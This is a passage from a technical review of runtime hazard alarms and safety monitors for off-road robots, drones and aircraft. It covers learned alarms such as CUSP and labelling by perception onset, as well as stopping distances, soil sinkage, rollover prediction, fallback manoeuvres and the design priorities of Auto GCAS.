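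*GAFT* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, August 2026) uses records of failures that did happen. The researchers let a small rover push through a forest and recorded a hazard only when contact with an obstacle immobilised it and a person had to step in. Forty such runs produced 124 images from just before the intervention. The images cover only two types of obstacle, pale fallen logs and short, dark pieces of wood sticking out of the ground.

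With so few examples, a network can memorise the scene instead of learning what traps the rover. Xu and colleagues checked for this by training networks on one type of obstacle and testing them on the other. They used the F2 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to finding hazards than to avoiding false alarms. Networks tuned directly on the labelled images scored at least 0.86 on the obstacle they had trained on and less than 0.03 on the other.

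GAFT first adjusts a general-purpose image model using 15,223 pairs of images and depth maps without hazard labels. This steers the model's attention towards nearby objects that rise between 5 and 50 centimetres above the ground. GAFT then trains a simple classifier on the labelled images. The average score on the unfamiliar obstacle was 0.38, compared with 0.06 for the unadjusted model.

GAFT still missed almost two-thirds of the hazard images. Xu and colleagues tested it only on recordings, so they don't know whether it would prevent entrapments. An adjustment that favours objects above the ground is also unlikely to help with slopes or ditches.

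### Marking the perception onset

A supervisor usually notices a danger and watches it develop before taking over, so training images labelled by the takeover show a robot that has already been in trouble for some time. Sa, Stulov and Bhageria (2026) call the takeover a "lagging" indicator in *ValueFormer*, their study of robot arms that make sandwiches. They start the "mistake" label 1.5 seconds before each takeover and leave the preceding 3.5 seconds out of that part of the training, because it is unclear whether anything had gone wrong by then. When they added these labels to a hand-labelled set, the share of mistakes flagged before the operator reacted rose from 35 to 95 percent at the same false-alarm rate.

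Moving every label by the same amount requires no extra annotation, but the gap between danger and reaction varies. In *BADAS*, Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues (2025) asked ten people certified in defensive driving to watch dashcam videos of 726 collisions and mark when they would have started to act. The median was 1.70 seconds before impact, but the middle 90 percent ranged from 0.70 to 3.47 seconds. *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge* (2025) uses a similar label, the earliest moment when a focused human can recognise that danger is about to occur.

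Kang and Seo apply this idea to off-road robots in CUSP, their alarm from October 2026. They define the perception onset as the moment when a human judges that continuing on the present path has become unsafe. Three annotators watch the video of each drive, mark the frame just before a takeover, then rewind to find the first frame at which continuing would lead into the hazard. The label is the median of their three times, so one careless mark has little effect. For example, if the marks were at 12.0, 12.5 and 15.0 seconds, the label would be 12.5 seconds, whereas the mean would be 13.2.

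### From a camera image to a risk score

CUSP runs alongside the planner and processes two images per second. An existing vision model, DINOv3, divides each image into patches and describes each patch with 768 numbers. CUSP projects the planner's chosen path onto the image as a corridor as wide as the robot and averages the patches inside it. This average describes the ground the robot is about to enter, and a second average over the whole image describes the surroundings. CUSP also computes how the corridor has changed over the past one and two seconds, which helps it detect ground that is getting worse.

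The same bank can be safe at low speed in a straight line but dangerous at high speed in a turn. CUSP therefore changes each image feature *x* to *x*(1 + γ) + β, where the network calculates γ and β from the robot's speed and the path's curvature. At the two test sites where the robot drove itself, CUSP detected 44 of 61 events with this method, compared with 36 when speed and curvature were added as two more inputs and 8 when they were left out.

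### Survival training

The six training sites supplied 163 onsets and 329 minutes of normal driving. Kang and Seo use survival analysis, which keeps the timing that an ordinary classifier trained on images labelled "hazard" or "safe" would discard. The method is common in medical studies, where some patients leave before the illness under study appears. Those patients' records still show that they were healthy until they left, just as a stretch of driving without an onset shows that the robot remained safe for that long.

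The same statistics can describe takeovers on roads. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) examines 1,887 episodes in which a car closed on the vehicle ahead, 308 of which ended with the driver-assistance system disengaging. Its model estimates the chance of disengagement in each quarter-second, so episodes without a disengagement also contribute information.

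CUSP divides the next 4 seconds into eight half-second bins. For each bin, the network estimates the probability that the onset will fall there if it has not come earlier. Suppose a training image comes 1.7 seconds before an onset, which places the onset in the fourth bin. The first three bins are then labeled as having no onset and the fourth as having one. Training ignores the last four bins because the onset has already happened by then. If no onset follows within 4 seconds, all eight bins are labeled as having no onset.

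This lets training use all 39,480 training images, even though there are only 163 onsets. The training set excludes images between the onset and the takeover, so the network learns what driving looks like as it becomes unsafe, not after it has been unsafe for several seconds.

Once the network has a probability *p* for each bin, it combines them into one score:

*s* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*₈)

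Each factor is the chance of getting through one bin without an onset, so the product is the chance of getting through all eight, and *s* is the chance of at least one onset within 4 seconds. In an invented example, if the onset probability is 0.02 in each of the first four bins and 0.10 in each of the last four, the score is 1 − 0.98⁴ × 0.90⁴, or about 0.39. In practice, the score only ranks moments by danger and is not a true probability. CUSP then standardises the score and uses CUSUM to add up any sustained excess.

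### Checking the labels against tilt

Annotators can disagree about when a slope became dangerous, so Kang and Seo also look for a physical sign. They combine roll and pitch into one measure of tilt, √(roll² + pitch²), and take its highest value in the 4 seconds before each onset. They measure how far this peak is from the median for normal driving, in units of the normal spread. A scaled peak of 1 or less gives the onset a weight of 0, and a scaled peak of 2 or more gives it a weight of 1. The weight rises linearly in between, so a scaled peak of 1.4 gives a weight of 0.4.

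Forty-nine of the 163 onsets received no weight. The images before them still count as evidence that no onset occurred earlier, but the network does not learn from the onsets themselves. CUSP uses tilt only in training, so the finished alarm relies on the camera, the planned path and the robot's speed.

### The test at five unseen sites

Kang and Seo tested CUSP on the same model of wheeled robot, a Clearpath Husky A200, at five sites that were not in the training data. A learned planner called NoMaD drove the robot at Sites I and II, and a person drove it remotely at the other three. CUSP did not influence the driving. An event counted as detected if an alarm came between the perception onset and the takeover.

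The comparison used nine existing methods, including LaND and PAAD. Most were not designed as alarms, so Kang and Seo converted their outputs into risk scores and gave each its best-performing alarm rule. Every method had the same target of ten false alarms per hour.

| Site | Who drove | Events | CUSP detections | Best baseline at that site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Planner | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| II | Planner | 50 | 40 | 20 |
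| III | Person | 28 | 16 | 6 |
| IV | Person | 13 | 4 | 3 |
| V | Person | 40 | 21 | 8 |
| **All sites** | | **142** | **85** | **26** |

The last figure in the table is lower than the sum of the column because no single baseline was best everywhere. PAAD and Wild Visual Navigation, a method that estimates traversability from images, each caught 26 events in total, and LaND caught 12.

At Site II the robot drove towards bushes and tree trunks that plainly filled its path, and several baselines also did fairly well there. At the other sites the path usually looked drivable, and the danger came from cross-slopes and banks. CUSP's advantage was larger at Sites III and V, where Kang and Seo give examples of slopes on which no other method raised an alarm. Across the three remotely driven sites, CUSP matched the best baseline's detection rate with fewer than 3 false alarms allowed per hour, while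 the baseline was allowed 10.

Of CUSP's 85 detections, 64 came more than 2 seconds before the takeover, which is 45 percent of all events. However, the alarm usually came well after the onset it was trained to predict, with a median delay of 3.7 seconds. Only 22 percent of all events had an alarm within 3 seconds of the onset. The scoring rules also discourage earlier alarms, because an alarm raised just before the onset counts as false, even though a supervisor might welcome it.

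### Which parts of the alarm matter

To find out what produced this result, Kang and Seo changed one part of CUSP at a time and repeated the test.

| Version | Detections out of 142 |
|---|---|
| Full CUSP | 85 |
| **Different labels** | |
| Takeover instead of perception onset | 34 |
| Every moment from onset to takeover labelled as an onset | 58 |
| **Different training** | |
| Each image classified as hazardous or safe | 9 |
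| Time until the onset predicted directly | 11 |
| Survival training with equal weights, ignoring tilt | 45 |
| **Different alarm rule** | |
| Single-sample limit | 53 |
| Weighted moving average | 37 |
| Sum over the last eight scores | 26 |

Training on takeovers reduced detections from 85 to 34 because the network learned to give very high scores. Images from just before a takeover show a robot already in serious trouble, which makes them easy to distinguish from normal driving. When the network mistakenly gives a very high score on safe ground, CUSUM stays above its limit for many images afterwards. A few such mistakes use up much of the false-alarm budget. Training on the onset produces more moderate scores, so occasional mistakes do less harm.

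This is good evidence for labelling the onset rather than the takeover, but it doesn't show that people must mark every onset by hand. Kang and Seo did not test the approach Sa and colleagues used for robot arms, which moves takeover labels earlier by a fixed time. If that worked nearly as well, a team could avoid most of the annotation.

The tilt weights raised detections from 45 to 85, but 32 of the 40 extra detections were at Site II. This is odd because the hazards there were mostly visible obstacles on level ground, which don't tilt the robot. Kang and Seo explain that dropping the doubtful onsets makes the network's highest scores stand out more. At Site II, the running sum reached about half the alarm limit with equal weights and about twice the limit with tilt weights.

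The number of detections also depends heavily on the exact form of the weighting. When the weight began to rise from a tilt peak of 0 instead of 1, detections fell to 41. Kang and Seo chose their settings using only the training sites, so they did not tune them to the test, but a result this sensitive to one choice may not carry over to other terrain.

The choice of alarm rule matters less than the training. Even with a single-sample limit, CUSP's score caught 53 events, twice as many as the best baseline. Using CUSUM instead caught 32 more, 20 of them at Site II, because hazards tended to raise the score only slightly but for several seconds. CUSUM also kept the false-alarm rate more consistent, whereas with the single-sample limit the rate ranged from 0 to 17.8 per hour across the five sites, despite the same target.

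### How far the results can be trusted

CUSP missed 57 of the 142 events. Accepting more false alarms would not recover most of them, because detection at the three remotely driven sites levelled off at about 60 percent. Kang and Seo suggest that the training data may contain too few examples of the missed hazards. More training cannot help with hazards that the robot's low camera could not see, such as a ditch behind a crest.

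The annotators knew that a takeover was coming when they looked for each onset, so their labels may be earlier than any judgment a supervisor watching live could have made. Because the test defines success with the same kind of label, the 85 detections measure agreement with the annotators. Nobody knows how many of those events would have damaged or stranded the robot.

A more serious weakness is that the tests at Sites III to V gave CUSP information that no alarm would have during a real drive. CUSP needs a planned path to select which part of the image to examine, but no planner was running, so Kang and Seo reconstructed the path from where the operator went next. LaND and PAAD received the same information, so the comparison with them is fair, but CUSP's detection rate could be different with a real plan. For example, the operator may already have been steering away from the danger.

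CUSP detected 44 of 61 events at Sites I and II, where the planned path was real. But 40 of those detections were at Site II, where most of the hazards were visible obstacles. The best evidence that CUSP can detect less obvious hazards with a real planned path therefore comes from Site I, where it detected 4 of 11 events. Most of the support for the main claim about CUSP, that it recognises danger on ground that looks drivable, comes from the sites with reconstructed paths.

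All the driving also used one type of robot, the Husky. A larger vehicle could safely cross some of the ground that was dangerous for the Husky, and a top-heavy one might roll over where the Husky would not. A team with a different vehicle would probably need to collect and annotate new takeovers. It would also have to decide how the vehicle should respond to an alarm, since CUSP doesn't provide a response. Kang and Seo propose learning a response from what people did between the onset and the takeover.

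### Is human judgment the right target?

Kang and Seo accept that the perception onset depends on the person and is not an objective safety boundary, but they argue that an alarm should still reproduce this judgment. This makes practical sense because supervisors already rely on the judgment, it covers hazards for which nobody has a reliable formula, and collecting it doesn't require wrecking robots.

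However, people misjudge terrain. *Things are looking (farther) up* summarises experiments in which observers overestimated the slope of hills by 5 to 25 degrees. If annotators do the same, they will mark some onsets too early, and the alarm will stop the robot on slopes it could have crossed. The size of the error may differ when people watch video from a robot's camera instead of standing in front of a hill.

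Annotators can agree on a label and still be wrong. In *Towards Zero-Shot Terrain Traversability Estimation*, Germann, Mints and Neubert (2025) asked seven people to rate from images how well two types of robot could cross patches of water, from 1 (smooth) to 4 (impassable). The standard deviation of their ratings was below 1 in most cases, which is only moderate agreement on such a short scale. None of them could see how deep the water was or how firm the ground was beneath it, so even a unanimous rating could have been wrong. Taking the median of three annotators' ratings reduces the effect of individual mistakes, but not of mistakes that all three make.

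In *Tele-Traversability*, a survey of remotely operated robots, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude that operators' assessments of risk depend on their experience, workload and trust in the robot. Novices tend to be more cautious, and busy operators rely more on whatever is most noticeable. An alarm trained on one team's takeovers may therefore reproduce that team's habits as well as its knowledge.

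The most dangerous errors come from hazards that people fail to notice. If a robot crosses treacherous ground by luck and nobody takes over, the log contains only normal driving, and survival training treats that log as evidence that no onset was near. Loose soil is a likely example. It misled Perseverance's drivers at Summerland Trail and would probably have misled annotators watching the same images. Tilt weights can't correct this, because they only reduce the influence of onsets that people marked.

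An alternative is to learn from where vehicles have driven. Bonilla and colleagues compared four versions of a traversability model on one route of about 1.1 kilometres. The version trained on human labels agreed best with human judgment on a standard set of images but needed 7 interventions in the field. Two versions trained on an all-terrain vehicle's tracks and similar ground nearby needed 3 each. The version trained on the tracks alone needed 8.

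This was a small trial on a single day, and people still decided when to intervene. It shows that one model can agree more closely with human labels than another and still require more interventions in the field. But tracks of successful driving are limited too, because they record where a vehicle got through and not how close it came to failing.

Human judgment is therefore a reasonable target for hazards people can see and assess, such as banks, ditches and dense bushes, but a poor one for soft ground. There, a monitor should also use slip and motor-current limits based on what the vehicle can survive. To find out how often the perception onset marks real danger, engineers could let a cheap, sturdy robot continue past it under controlled conditions, much as Xu and colleagues let their rover get stuck.

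## Slowing, rerouting or stopping a ground vehicle in time

The lead time that an alarm gives depends on how much distance the vehicle needs to stop:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

The first term is the distance the vehicle covers before it starts braking, and the second is the braking distance. Suppose a robot travels at 4 metres per second, brakes at 2 metres per second squared and takes 0.5 seconds to start braking. It covers 4 × 0.5 = 2 metres before braking and 4² / (2 × 2) = 4 metres while braking, or 6 metres in all. If a person has to react first and needs another 2.5 seconds, the robot travels another 10 metres and stops after 16 metres.

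The 2.5 seconds, also used in the Texas transportation department's *Sight Distance*, is an allowance for a driver already at the wheel, so a remote supervisor may need longer.

### Sensor range, slopes and loose soil

The stopping distance limits how fast a vehicle can safely travel with a given sensor range. *AlphaTruck* (Rana, Thorpe and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-fifth-scale truck that drives itself off-road at 6 to 10 metres per second. Above about 10 metres per second, its sensor range leaves too little time to react. At that speed, its planner plans 2 seconds, or 20 metres, ahead. With the delay and braking of the example robot, a stop from 10 metres per second would take 30 metres, so the vehicle could not stop within the planned path. To stop within 20 metres, it would have to slow to 8 metres per second or brake at 3.3 metres per second squared.

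Downhill slopes weaken braking. According to LibreTexts' *Sight Distance*, a chapter in an open engineering textbook, deceleration on a gentle downhill slope is roughly *g*(*f* − *G*), where *g* is gravity, *f* is the friction coefficient and *G* is the slope's rise divided by its run. The example robot decelerates at 2 metres per second squared on level ground, which corresponds to an *f* of about 0.2. On a 9 percent downhill slope, its deceleration falls to 1.1 metres per second squared and its braking distance grows from 4 metres to 7.2, an increase of 79 percent. In TxDOT's figures, the same slope adds only about 35 percent to a car's braking distance from 50 miles per hour, because the road offers more grip. On a slope of about 20 percent, or 11.5 degrees, gravity would cancel the robot's braking.

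| Illustrative case | Automatic stop | Stop after a person reacts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s on level ground | 6 m | 16 m |
| 4 m/s on a 9 percent downhill slope | 9.2 m | 19.2 m |
| 4 m/s on loose soil that halves the deceleration | 10 m | 20 m |
| 8 m/s on level ground | 20 m | 40 m |

Loose ground also changes the best way to brake. Forkenbrock, Flick and Garrott (1998), in *A Comprehensive Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Test Track Performance Evaluation*, tested nine cars and light trucks with anti-lock brakes on and off. Anti-lock brakes shortened most stops but lengthened stops on loose gravel by an average of 27.2 percent. A locked wheel digs into the gravel and slows the vehicle more than a wheel that keeps rolling.

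*Development of a hybrid model-based data-driven collision avoidance algorithm for vehicles* (Lecompte, Therrien and Girard, 2022) found much the same in 330 tests of a one-fifth-scale car, covering five braking and steering manoeuvres at 1 to 3 metres per second. Anti-lock braking usually worked best on hard surfaces, and locking the front wheels usually worked best in a layer of sand or clay. But locked front wheels can't steer, so a monitor on loose ground may have to choose between the shortest stop and a swerve. The stopping distance it assumes should come from tests on the worst soil the vehicle is likely to meet, with the braking method the vehicle will use there.

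### Predicting how far the wheels will sink

The monitor that Naik and colleagues designed tries to identify soft ground while the vehicle still has room to avoid it. It takes soil types from a map and predicts sinkage with the Bekker relation. As *Modeling of the interaction of rigid wheels with dry granular media* (2019) explains, this is a partly empirical formula for how far a plate sinks when pressed into soil:

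*p* = (*k*₁ / *b* + *k*₂) × *z*ⁿ

Here *p* is the pressure, *z* is the sinkage and *b* is the smaller dimension of the contact patch. Engineers measure *k*₁, *k*₂ and *n* for each soil. The two *k* values describe its stiffness, and *n* describes how its resistance changes with depth. For example, if *k*₁ / *b* + *k*₂ is 500 kilopascals per metre and *n* is 1, a wheel that exerts 20 kilopascals sinks 20 / 500 = 0.04 metres, or 4 centimetres.

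The 20 percent margin that Naik and colleagues put on each soil parameter can greatly change the predicted sinkage. If the hypothetical soil is 20 percent less stiff, the wheel sinks 5 centimetres. If *n* is also 20 percent higher, it sinks 8.2 centimetres, more than double the original prediction.

This margin covers errors in the soil parameters but not in the formula. *RoverDevKit* (2026), a design tool for small lunar rovers, compares a Bekker-type wheel model with measurements. Such models typically have errors of 20 to 30 percent in a wheel's pulling force, but for one small wheel the model overpredicted sinkage by a median of 385 percent. It predicted about 24 millimetres almost regardless of the soil's stiffness, so varying the stiffness by 20 percent would not have revealed the problem. Overpredicting sinkage causes false alarms, while underpredicting it would cause a monitor to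 miss real hazards.

A robot can also measure the soil directly. *Predict the Rover Mobility over Soft Terrain using Articulated Wheeled Bevameter* (2022) describes a robot arm that presses a test wheel into the ground before the robot drives onto it. The measurement accounts for moisture, which can make standard values for a soil type badly wrong. But the arm reaches only a short distance, so the method suits a slow rover better than a robot that needs 6 metres to stop.

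### Slowing, replanning and halting

The monitor has separate limits for sinkage and rollover risk. In the simulation, Naik and colleagues add the predicted sinkage penalty to 2.5 times a slope-based penalty, and treat areas with a high total as unsafe. The monitor pads each unsafe area so that the vehicle has room to turn or stop before reaching it.

When an unsafe area comes within sensor range, the vehicle slows to 2 metres per second, even if its path doesn't cross the area, so that it can take more sensor readings before it gets there. If the path runs into the padding around the area, the monitor calculates how long the planner has to supply a new path. If that time runs out, the vehicle stops at the last location the monitor has verified as safe. The vehicle returns to normal speed after ten safe updates.

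Naik and colleagues tested this on ten random maps of 100 by 100 metres, with soils from loam to sand, and repeated the test with different uncertainty margins on the soil parameters. In the table, a violation means the vehicle entered high-cost ground, and an intervention is a slowdown or a new path.

| Uncertainty margin | Distance | Time | Violations | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 125 m | 25.0 s | 12 | 0 |
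| 5 percent | 130 m | 27.6 s | 5 | 2 |
| 10 percent | 135 m | 30.8 s | 3 | 4 |
| 15 percent | 142 m | 34.9 s | 2 | 6 |
| 20 percent | 148 m | 39.5 s | 1 | 9 |
| 25 percent | 156 m | 45.8 s | 0 | 12 |
| 30 percent | 165 m | 52.3 s | 0 | 15 |

The first 5 percent of margin removed seven violations and added 2.6 seconds to the trip. Going from 20 to 25 percent removed only one more and added 6.3 seconds. Naik and colleagues consider 20 percent the best balance, although trips then took 58 percent longer than without the monitor and one violation remained. That is reasonable if a violation means a slow, muddy crossing, but 25 percent is better if it means losing the vehicle, because avoiding that loss is worth the extra 6.3 seconds.

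However, the simulation shows only that the monitor keeps the vehicle away from ground that the Bekker model rates as bad, not whether a real vehicle would sink or roll over there. The simulated monitor was also given the exact height of the ground, and Naik and colleagues leave real sensor noise and delays for later work. Halting, the monitor's most drastic response, has the least evidence behind it, because none of the random trials led to a halt and they set up a separate case to demonstrate one.

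The bench test doesn't fill these gaps. Its static load can help check how sinkage depends on pressure, but it doesn't reproduce how a driven wheel digs in when it slips, as Opportunity's wheels did on sol 446. The test also can't show whether the monitor would intervene early enough on a moving vehicle.

### An error in the time calculation

To work out how long the planner has, the monitor needs to know how far the vehicle travels while slowing from its current speed *v* to the minimum speed *v*min. Naik and colleagues calculate this distance as (*v* − *v*min)² / 2*a*, where *a* is the deceleration. With constant deceleration, the correct formula, which LibreTexts derives, is

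slowing distance = (*v*² − *v*min²) / 2*a*

For a vehicle that slows from 4 to 2 metres per second at 2 metres per second squared, the monitor's formula gives a braking distance of (4 − 2)² / 4 = 1 metre. The correct distance is (16 − 4) / 4 = 3 metres, because the vehicle takes 1 second to slow down and averages 3 metres per second. The monitor's formula would be right only if the bad ground were moving away at 2 metres per second.

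The error makes the monitor overestimate the time left. Suppose the padding begins 7 metres ahead. After slowing down, the vehicle is 4 metres away and will arrive in 2 seconds at its new speed. The monitor calculates 6 metres and 3 seconds, so it could still be waiting for a new path when the vehicle enters the padding. The error grows with the speed before braking. If the vehicle slowed from 5 metres per second, the monitor would overestimate the distance by 3 metres and the time by 1.5 seconds.

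The two formulas agree when the minimum speed is zero, so a test that only brakes the vehicle to a standstill would not reveal the mistake. The mistake is easy to correct, and the padding may offset some of it. But no random trial led to a halt, so the published results cannot show how much it matters. Even the corrected formula leaves out the delay before braking. At 4 metres per second, a half-second delay would make the vehicle travel another 2 metres.

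### Checking predicted states

A monitor can predict where the planner's command will lead and check each state along the way, so that it intervenes while the vehicle can still recover. In *A Runtime Monitor for Platform Protection Against Skid-steer Untripped Rollovers*, Dietrich, Pohland and colleagues (2023) apply this method to rollovers caused by a robot's own manoeuvres. Their monitor intercepts each command from the planner, predicts whether the robot will stay stable and adjusts the command if it won't. They demonstrated it in simulation and on physical robots.

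The prediction has to cover the right cause of rollover. Baxter, Epureanu and colleagues (2026), in *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy*, built a planner that plans 4 seconds ahead and calculates the energy needed to tip the vehicle over, which depends on how far the centre of mass would have to rise. With the dimensions of their 969-kilogram test vehicle, the formula gives a rise of 26 centimetres on level ground but only 8 when the vehicle leans 20 degrees to one side.

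They compared this with a common rule that limits sideways acceleration. Their vehicle could withstand 5.0 metres per second squared without tipping, but the ground at the test site had a friction coefficient of about 0.4, which allows a sideways acceleration of about 3.9. The tyres would therefore slide before the vehicle reached the limit. A monitor with that rule would never have raised an alarm there, even if a bump or rut were about to roll the vehicle over.

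In 9,900 simulated runs, vehicles rolled over less often with the energy-based planner than with the other planner wherever the rates clearly differed. In trials with a full-size vehicle, the energy-based planner completed all 24 runs and the other completed 23 of 24, which is too close to show a difference. Both planners had a detailed map of the ground in advance, which a monitor on new terrain would not have.

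Predicting future states may also improve a mission's chances of success. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* reports that in a highway simulation with deliberately faulty commands, a monitor that checked only the present state left the success rate at 44 percent, the same as with no monitor. Checking predicted states for both vehicle safety and the mission's requirements raised it to 73 percent, while checking them for safety alone raised it only to 48 percent. The success rate was 52 percent when the monitor looked one step ahead, 72 percent with four steps and 73 percent with eight.

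In all 30 runs that still failed, the fallback had started but was not enough. A better prediction won't help if the vehicle has no adequate response, and on rough ground the usual responses can themselves be dangerous.

### When the intervention is the hazard

Baxter and colleagues point out that a vehicle can climb a steep hill of loose soil only if it is going fast enough at the bottom. Even slowing down, which seems the mildest intervention, could leave the vehicle stuck if the monitor does it halfway up, so any slowing should happen before the climb.

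Rerouting has a similar problem, because a new path often requires a turn. *RAMP* (2022), a navigation system for fast off-road robots, treats turning on a slope as one of the most dangerous manoeuvres, since the robot can easily end up on its belly with its wheels off the ground. On slopes steeper than about 15 degrees, it keeps the robot's heading within about 30 degrees of straight uphill or downhill. A monitor that requests a detour on a hillside should apply the same restriction to the new path.

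Stopping does not necessarily reduce risk to an acceptable level. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) stress this in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, which considers remotely driven road vehicles that lose their connection. A car that brakes hard in its lane may be hit from behind. *Automated vehicles* (2026) argues that a car that has stopped in a motorway lane should try to rejoin the traffic or reach the hard shoulder. The safety of a stop therefore depends on where it happens, as it also does off-road, though for different reasons.

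A vehicle parked on a side slope can keep tilting if its downhill wheels sink. For Baxter and colleagues' vehicle, 10 centimetres of extra sinkage on the downhill side would add about 4.5 degrees of lean. If the vehicle was already leaning 20 degrees, its centre of mass would then need to rise only 5 centimetres for it to tip over, instead of 8.

In soft soil, the right response depends on whether the wheels still grip. If they are spinning, stopping keeps them from digging deeper, which is why Mars rovers stop at a slip limit. If the vehicle is still moving well, it may be safer to continue to firm ground, because wet soil can keep sinking under a stopped vehicle and starting again takes more grip than continuing to roll.

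Stopping near a fire is unsafe because the fire can move. A fire 300 metres away that advances at 1 metre per second will reach a parked vehicle in 5 minutes, even if the vehicle is on firm ground. A monitor that treats every hazard as a fixed place on a map would classify that stop as safe.

Remote operators can't help a vehicle that has lost its radio link. Rana and colleagues' truck cuts its motor power when this happens. That makes sense for a test vehicle with people nearby, but on a long mission it would strand the truck where it has no signal. Cutting power also doesn't apply the brakes, so a vehicle on a slope could keep rolling.

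The monitor must choose a safe stopping place in advance. If the last 8 metres before a ditch are on a side slope too steep to stop on safely, a robot that takes 6 metres to stop must begin its response at least 14 metres from the ditch.

### Halting, backing out or waiting for a person

| Response | Works when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | The ground is firm and fairly level, and the hazard isn't moving | The ground gives way or the danger approaches |
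| Back out along the known track | The wheels still grip and the vehicle knows its position | The wheels are spinning, the track has collapsed or the danger is behind |
| Wait for a person | The vehicle is safe where it is and has a working link | Nobody can reach it, or the situation worsens before they answer |

Stopping is the best default because it is simple, quick and easy to test. It also allows the vehicle to take other actions later, provided it can start again.

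A vehicle that backs out returns over ground it has just crossed safely. It can also reverse straight down a hill without turning across the slope. But the ground may not hold a second time, since the first pass may have broken a crust or loosened the soil. The vehicle also needs to steer accurately in reverse, often with poorer sensors at the back. It should move slowly, check its slip and stop if the wheels begin to spin.

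Waiting for a supervisor's decision is worthwhile when the monitor can't determine which way out is safest. The supervisor may recognise from the images that apparent water is only a shadow, or that the ground on one side is firmer. But the vehicle must already have stopped in a safe place before it waits. The wait also needs a time limit, with an action for the vehicle to take if nobody answers.

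A robot that has lost its communication link could return to the last place where it had a signal. The robot can do this only if it has recorded the signal strength along its track and kept enough battery charge for the trip back.

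## Intervening in flight, where the vehicle cannot simply stop

A rover can stop on firm ground and wait there for days, but an aircraft cannot do this in flight. A multirotor drone drains its battery while it hovers, and a fixed-wing aircraft must keep moving to stay in the air. The monitor must therefore choose among manoeuvres that each carry their own risk.

| Fallback | What it needs | What can go wrong |
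|---|---|---|
| Climb | Spare power and enough airspeed | The aircraft stalls or climbs too slowly to clear the ground |
| Hover, or circle in a fixed-wing aircraft | Energy and a good estimate of position and speed | The battery runs down while the hazard remains; circling takes up room |
| Return to a set landing point | The same, plus a clear route | The route crosses high ground or people |
| Land at once | Control of the aircraft | There is water, a road or a steep slope below |
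| Open a parachute | Enough height for it to open | The drone drifts with the wind and can't steer |

Waiting can also put a landing point out of reach. Suppose a drone has 200 seconds of flight left when the alarm comes and flies at 10 metres per second, so it can reach a landing point 2 kilometres away in still air. If it first hovers for a minute while the supervisor studies its images, its range falls to 1.4 kilometres, and it can no longer reach a landing point 1.5 kilometres away.

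### The last moment for a climb

In another invented example, a fixed-wing drone flies level at 20 metres per second towards a ridge 600 metres ahead. The crest is 40 metres above the drone, which can climb at 4 metres per second without slowing down. To clear the crest by 10 metres, the drone must gain 50 metres, which takes 12.5 seconds and 250 metres of forward travel. A 1-second delay between the alarm and the climb adds 20 metres. The alarm must therefore come at least 270 metres before the crest, so the monitor has at most (600 − 270) / 20 = 16.5 seconds to raise it.

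That answer holds only if the hillside is steep. If the ground instead rises steadily by 1 metre in every 10, it comes within 10 metres of the drone's altitude 500 metres before the crest. The drone gains 2 metres in every 10, so it can outclimb this hill, but it must start climbing before that point. The alarm must sound at least 520 metres before the crest, a point the drone will reach in only 4 seconds. A monitor that checked only the highest point would not raise the alarm until after the drone had hit the hillside.

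The drone can also avoid the ridge by making a level turn. The turn's radius is *v*² / (*g* × tan *b*), where *v* is the speed, *g* is gravitational acceleration and *b* is the bank angle. At 20 metres per second and a bank of 30 degrees, the radius is 71 metres. The 1-second delay adds 20 metres, so the drone needs 91 metres to turn parallel to the ridge.

| Hillside | Latest alarm for a climb | Latest alarm for a turn |
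|---|---|---|
| Rises 4 metres in 10 | 270 m before the crest | 216 m before the crest |
| Rises 1 metre in 10 | 520 m before the crest | 591 m before the crest |

A monitor that can use either escape can wait until the later of the two moments, so it will interrupt fewer safe flights. It also has to allow for wind. A tailwind of 5 metres per second would carry the drone farther during the same climb, so the monitor would have to raise the alarm at least 338 metres before the crest of the steep hill, rather than 270.

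### How Auto GCAS works

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the unconscious F-16 student out of a dive over Arizona. The US Air Force, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed it to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. According to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024), such accidents cause 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths.

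Thuloweit's Air Force article, *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, describes how the Auto GCAS software continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a terrain profile built from onboard elevation data. As soon as the predicted path touches the profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 G, or five times normal gravity, until the aircraft is clear.

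The map and the prediction both contain errors, so ground-collision systems add a buffer to the mapped height of the terrain. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Details* puts the buffer at a couple of hundred feet. Part of it allows for the height an aircraft loses while the software computes.

A hard pull-up lets the system wait longer. If an aircraft dives at an angle γ and pulls up at *n* G with constant speed, it loses roughly this much height before it is level:

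height lost = *v*² × (1 − cos γ) / (*g* × (*n* − 1))

For example, a jet diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres per second loses about 470 metres of altitude in a 5-G pull-up and 1,870 metres in a 2-G one. It descends at 177 metres per second, so the gentler recovery would have to start about 8 seconds earlier. In those 8 seconds, a pilot who was diving on purpose might have pulled up unaided.

### Why avoiding the ground comes last

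Auto GCAS has three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* explains that pilots switch off a system that keeps interfering, which is why preventing collisions comes last even though it is the system's purpose. For example, a system that could prevent 98 percent of crashes would prevent only 49 percent if pilots left it off half the time, which is worse than a system that could prevent 90 percent and always stayed on.

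The design paper *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. The developers worked out what counts as a nuisance partly by using a recovery system that pilots activate themselves.

"Do no harm" ranks first because an automatic manoeuvre can cause a crash. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)*, propose rules for certifying the technology on light aircraft. They wrote the report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but it is not FAA policy. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as evidence that engineers must count the crashes a safety system could cause as well as those it prevents.

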